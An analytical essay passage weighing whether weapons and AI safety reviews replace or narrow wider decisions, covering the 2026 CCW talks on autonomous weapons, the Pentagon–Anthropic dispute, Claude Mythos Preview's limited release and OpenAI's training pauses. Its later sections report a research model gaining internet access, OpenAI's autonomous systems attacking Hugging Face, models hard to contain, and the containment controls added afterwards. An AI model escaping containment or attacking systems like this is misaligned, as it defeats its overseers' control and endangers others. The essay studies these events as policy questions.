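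This counts against the theory that powerful states offered reviews in place of a treaty, because states that wanted a convincing substitute had every reason to strengthen the paragraph on reviews. The United States already requires its own forces to review modified weapons, so it was objecting to the wording or to an international commitment, not to the practice. The wording was flawed because, as Britain pointed out, reviewers would have had to check whether the modification itself was lawful, when what matters is whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully. The report that the group adopted on September 4 left out the review of modified weapons.

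A critic could answer that a loosely worded promise is a better excuse than a strict duty, because it does not require a government to do anything. That may be true of the United States, which argued in November that existing law is enough and relies on reviews to apply it. But if a government already holds a position, its excuse for that position does not explain why it holds it.

### What the September report left out

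The talks are better evidence of narrowing, where people discuss only what a review can test. On September 3 the US delegation asked the group to tie several measures, including those on testing and on bias in the weapons' software, to the purpose of complying with humanitarian law. Switzerland replied that states should be able to go beyond that law if a measure was useful for other reasons.

The final text mostly followed the American view. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after officials had switched off the cameras and asked campaigners to leave. They removed the provision on ethical considerations, a requirement that people review any military target identified by AI before an attack, and the words "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch's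 *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final report no longer covered the design and development of these weapons, and that its scope had narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law alone.

There were reasonable arguments for some of these cuts. Israel complained that nobody had explained what standard "traceable" would set or how it related to humanitarian law, and a commander cannot follow a rule without knowing what it means. Turkey observed that no learning system can be perfectly predictable. Pakistan agreed and offered to qualify the word, but argued that nobody could hold people accountable for a weapon whose decisions left no trace. Negotiators could probably have settled these points with small changes in wording. The deletion of ethical considerations is harder to defend on drafting grounds, since the December version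 had asked only for "due regard".

What remained was close to the list a legal reviewer already checks. It offered little support for the belief that no machine should choose a human target. But the objection did not disappear from the talks. At the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later, Panama regretted the loss of the ethical considerations, and Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. These complaints show that national reviews had not made diplomats forget about ethics. The scope narrowed because two governments insisted on humanitarian law as the only standard and could block a report that used any other.

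### The November conference

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the review conference opened in Geneva, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

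Løvold, whose organisation, Lex International, wants a treaty, tracked how the proposal was weakened over the week. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening states had bracketed all its operative parts as disputed, and were discussing a protocol that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. On Friday night the protocol became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

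States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the instrument could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically.

The consensus rule explains this outcome much better than reviews do. Any one member of the CCW can block an agreement, so the 70 parties that wanted negotiations could not start them without Russia's consent. Russia did the most to block negotiations, and it hardly relied on reviews in doing so. Austria, Belgium and New Zealand have known review procedures, and Mexico has said it respects Article 36, yet all four sponsored the proposal for negotiations, so reviews had not satisfied them. If no state had ever suggested better reviews, the conference would probably have ended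 the same way.

One small piece of evidence points towards delay. A week after refusing the provision on modified weapons, the United States said the review of modifications was a subject on which the expert group "simply needs more time". It asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Earlier in the same meeting, Austria had warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. An open question about reviews was therefore one reason the United States gave for longer talks. It also gave others, such as the need to work out how existing rules apply, and it did not promise to support a treaty once the experts had dealt with modifications.

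Reviews do not seem to have taken much of the negotiators' time either. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. On September 3 it spent only a few minutes on the paragraph about reviews before the chair set it aside. He reserved that evening for discussing human control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic more directly raised the question of whether a lawful use needs further justification. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

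In February 2026, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. He also feared that AI could combine scattered records about people, each of which the government could obtain legally, into a form of surveillance the law had not foreseen. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It held that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how they operate. That is a serious argument, because a commander who relies on software in a war needs to know that the manufacturer cannot stop an operation halfway through.

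On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

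In its dealings with Anthropic, the government treated legality as the only test, so the company could not exclude any lawful use. But the Pentagon's own 2023 directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, even in cases where the law would not. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, and IANS reported in late September that the Pentagon had not yet released the new version. A rule that the government can rewrite on its own gives a supplier little assurance, which may be why Anthropic wanted the limits in writing.

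This resembles substitution, where people treat passing a review as permission to deploy, but neither side is known to have relied on a weapons review of Claude. Officials answered a moral objection by pointing to the law in general, not by saying that a reviewer had settled the matter. There may well have been something to review. IANS also relays a Washington Post report that an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces pick out almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and Buchan would count such software as a means of warfare under Article 36. The United States is not bound by that article, and if its lawyers reviewed the chatbot as a matter of policy, the finding is not public.

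The dispute was also about control, which explains it at least as well. If Congress had debated and approved autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would still have refused to let a supplier forbid them, probably with more confidence. If Anthropic had won its assurances, the result would have been a private contract between a company and a ministry, not the public decision that critics of reviews have in mind. The courts did not make that decision either. They had to decide whether the government could lawfully apply the label to Anthropic, which did not require them to consider whether Claude should ever select a target.

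### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it to selected companies and other organisations so that they could find such flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold the model back.

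This is the clearest evidence in the four cases that reviews have not replaced wider decisions. A company that relied on its policy alone would have released the model, since nothing in the policy forbade it. Anthropic's leaders considered a danger for which the policy, as rewritten in February, had no threshold, and decided that it mattered more than a general release. The review's tests informed this wider judgment, because testers had found the flaws that made the danger plain.

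The company may also have had motives other than caution. A restricted launch brings publicity, pleases large customers and limits the company's liability if an attacker misuses the model. But a general release would presumably have brought in more money, so caution is still the most natural explanation for at least part of the decision.

Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to this decision, though. The company decided that the model was too dangerous for the public and chose dozens of organisations that could use it anyway. A hospital or a small country's power company that was left off the list had the same interest in finding flaws in its own systems before an attacker did, but it had no official to appeal to. Anthropic could also have reversed the decision the next day without breaking its policy.

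OpenAI similarly decided to restrict access to Astra's full cyber abilities, but it did so because its framework called for stronger safeguards, whereas no rule required Anthropic's executives to act. The main practical difference is that outsiders could hold OpenAI to its framework, at least until the company rewrote it.

### Dangers that arise before release

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes this second pause, and what it changed afterwards, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

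A review before release could not have prevented the September incident, because the model was still in research. Suppose a company trains a model in January, lets its staff use it from February and tests it formally in June for a launch in July. If the model gets out of its test environment in March, the June review will come three months too late to prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems earlier in the year had already given outsiders reason to worry about this.

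The evidence is mixed on whether this was narrowing, in which a framework built around release drew attention away from training. OpenAI's 2025 framework did cover development, since a model that reached the Critical level could trigger a halt. A company that knows containment matters can also fail to contain a model for ordinary reasons, such as a badly configured network. To show that the framework was at fault, someone would need internal records of staff neglecting the risk because it was not on their checklist.

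OpenAI's response partly fits Power's observation that people answer a failed audit by asking for more auditing. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases. But it also made physical and technical changes that don't depend on a reviewer reaching the right conclusion beforehand. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

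Moving the review earlier brings AI testing closer to Article 36, which applies from the study of a weapon onwards. However, a missile that is still being designed cannot hurt anyone, so a legal review at that stage happens before the missile can do harm. An AI model may be able to do damage during the training that produces the ability a reviewer wants to test, and before that training there may be only a forecast to review.

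On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

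Employees' comments to a reporter are direct evidence of their worries but only indirect evidence of the danger. They do suggest that the test results started the discussion inside these companies rather than ending it. Staff were arguing about whether to train such models at all, a much larger question than whether one of them had crossed a threshold.

They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this would comply with any rule that applies only to release, even while using the model every day to write code and build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. A legislature that required approval only before release could make this problem worse by giving companies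 a reason to keep their most dangerous models internal, where outsiders are least able to see them.

### Which mechanisms have support

Delegation has the most support of the four mechanisms, at least as a description of what happens. Anthropic's executives decided who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's decided when it was safe to resume training. No legislature had limited either decision, and nobody accountable to the public had to confirm it. Whether reviews caused this is much less clear. The companies would have had the same power if they had never tested a model, because no US law required them to ask anyone's permission. The Geneva talks are different because the lawyers there were acting for governments.

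The final report in Geneva dropped ethics and most law other than humanitarian law, which is good evidence that the discussion there narrowed. Reviews may have contributed to this a little by making it seem natural to discuss autonomous weapons as a question of legal compliance, but the opposition of two powerful states is enough to explain the result. It is plausible but unproved that a focus on release led people at OpenAI to overlook the dangers of training.

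It is doubtful that reviews have taken the place of wider decisions. The Pentagon treated lawful use as sufficient, but apparently without pointing to a review, and Anthropic held back a model that its own policy would have let it release. Neither case rules out that a minister has approved a weapon solely because a lawyer had cleared it. Most such decisions are secret, so the ones that become public are probably those to which somebody objected.

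The idea that reviews delay binding rules remains conjecture. The best evidence for it, the American request for more time to discuss modified weapons, is weak. The evidence against it is stronger. Several of the governments that pressed hardest for a treaty already review their weapons, and the states that blocked the treaty did not want firm wording on reviews either.
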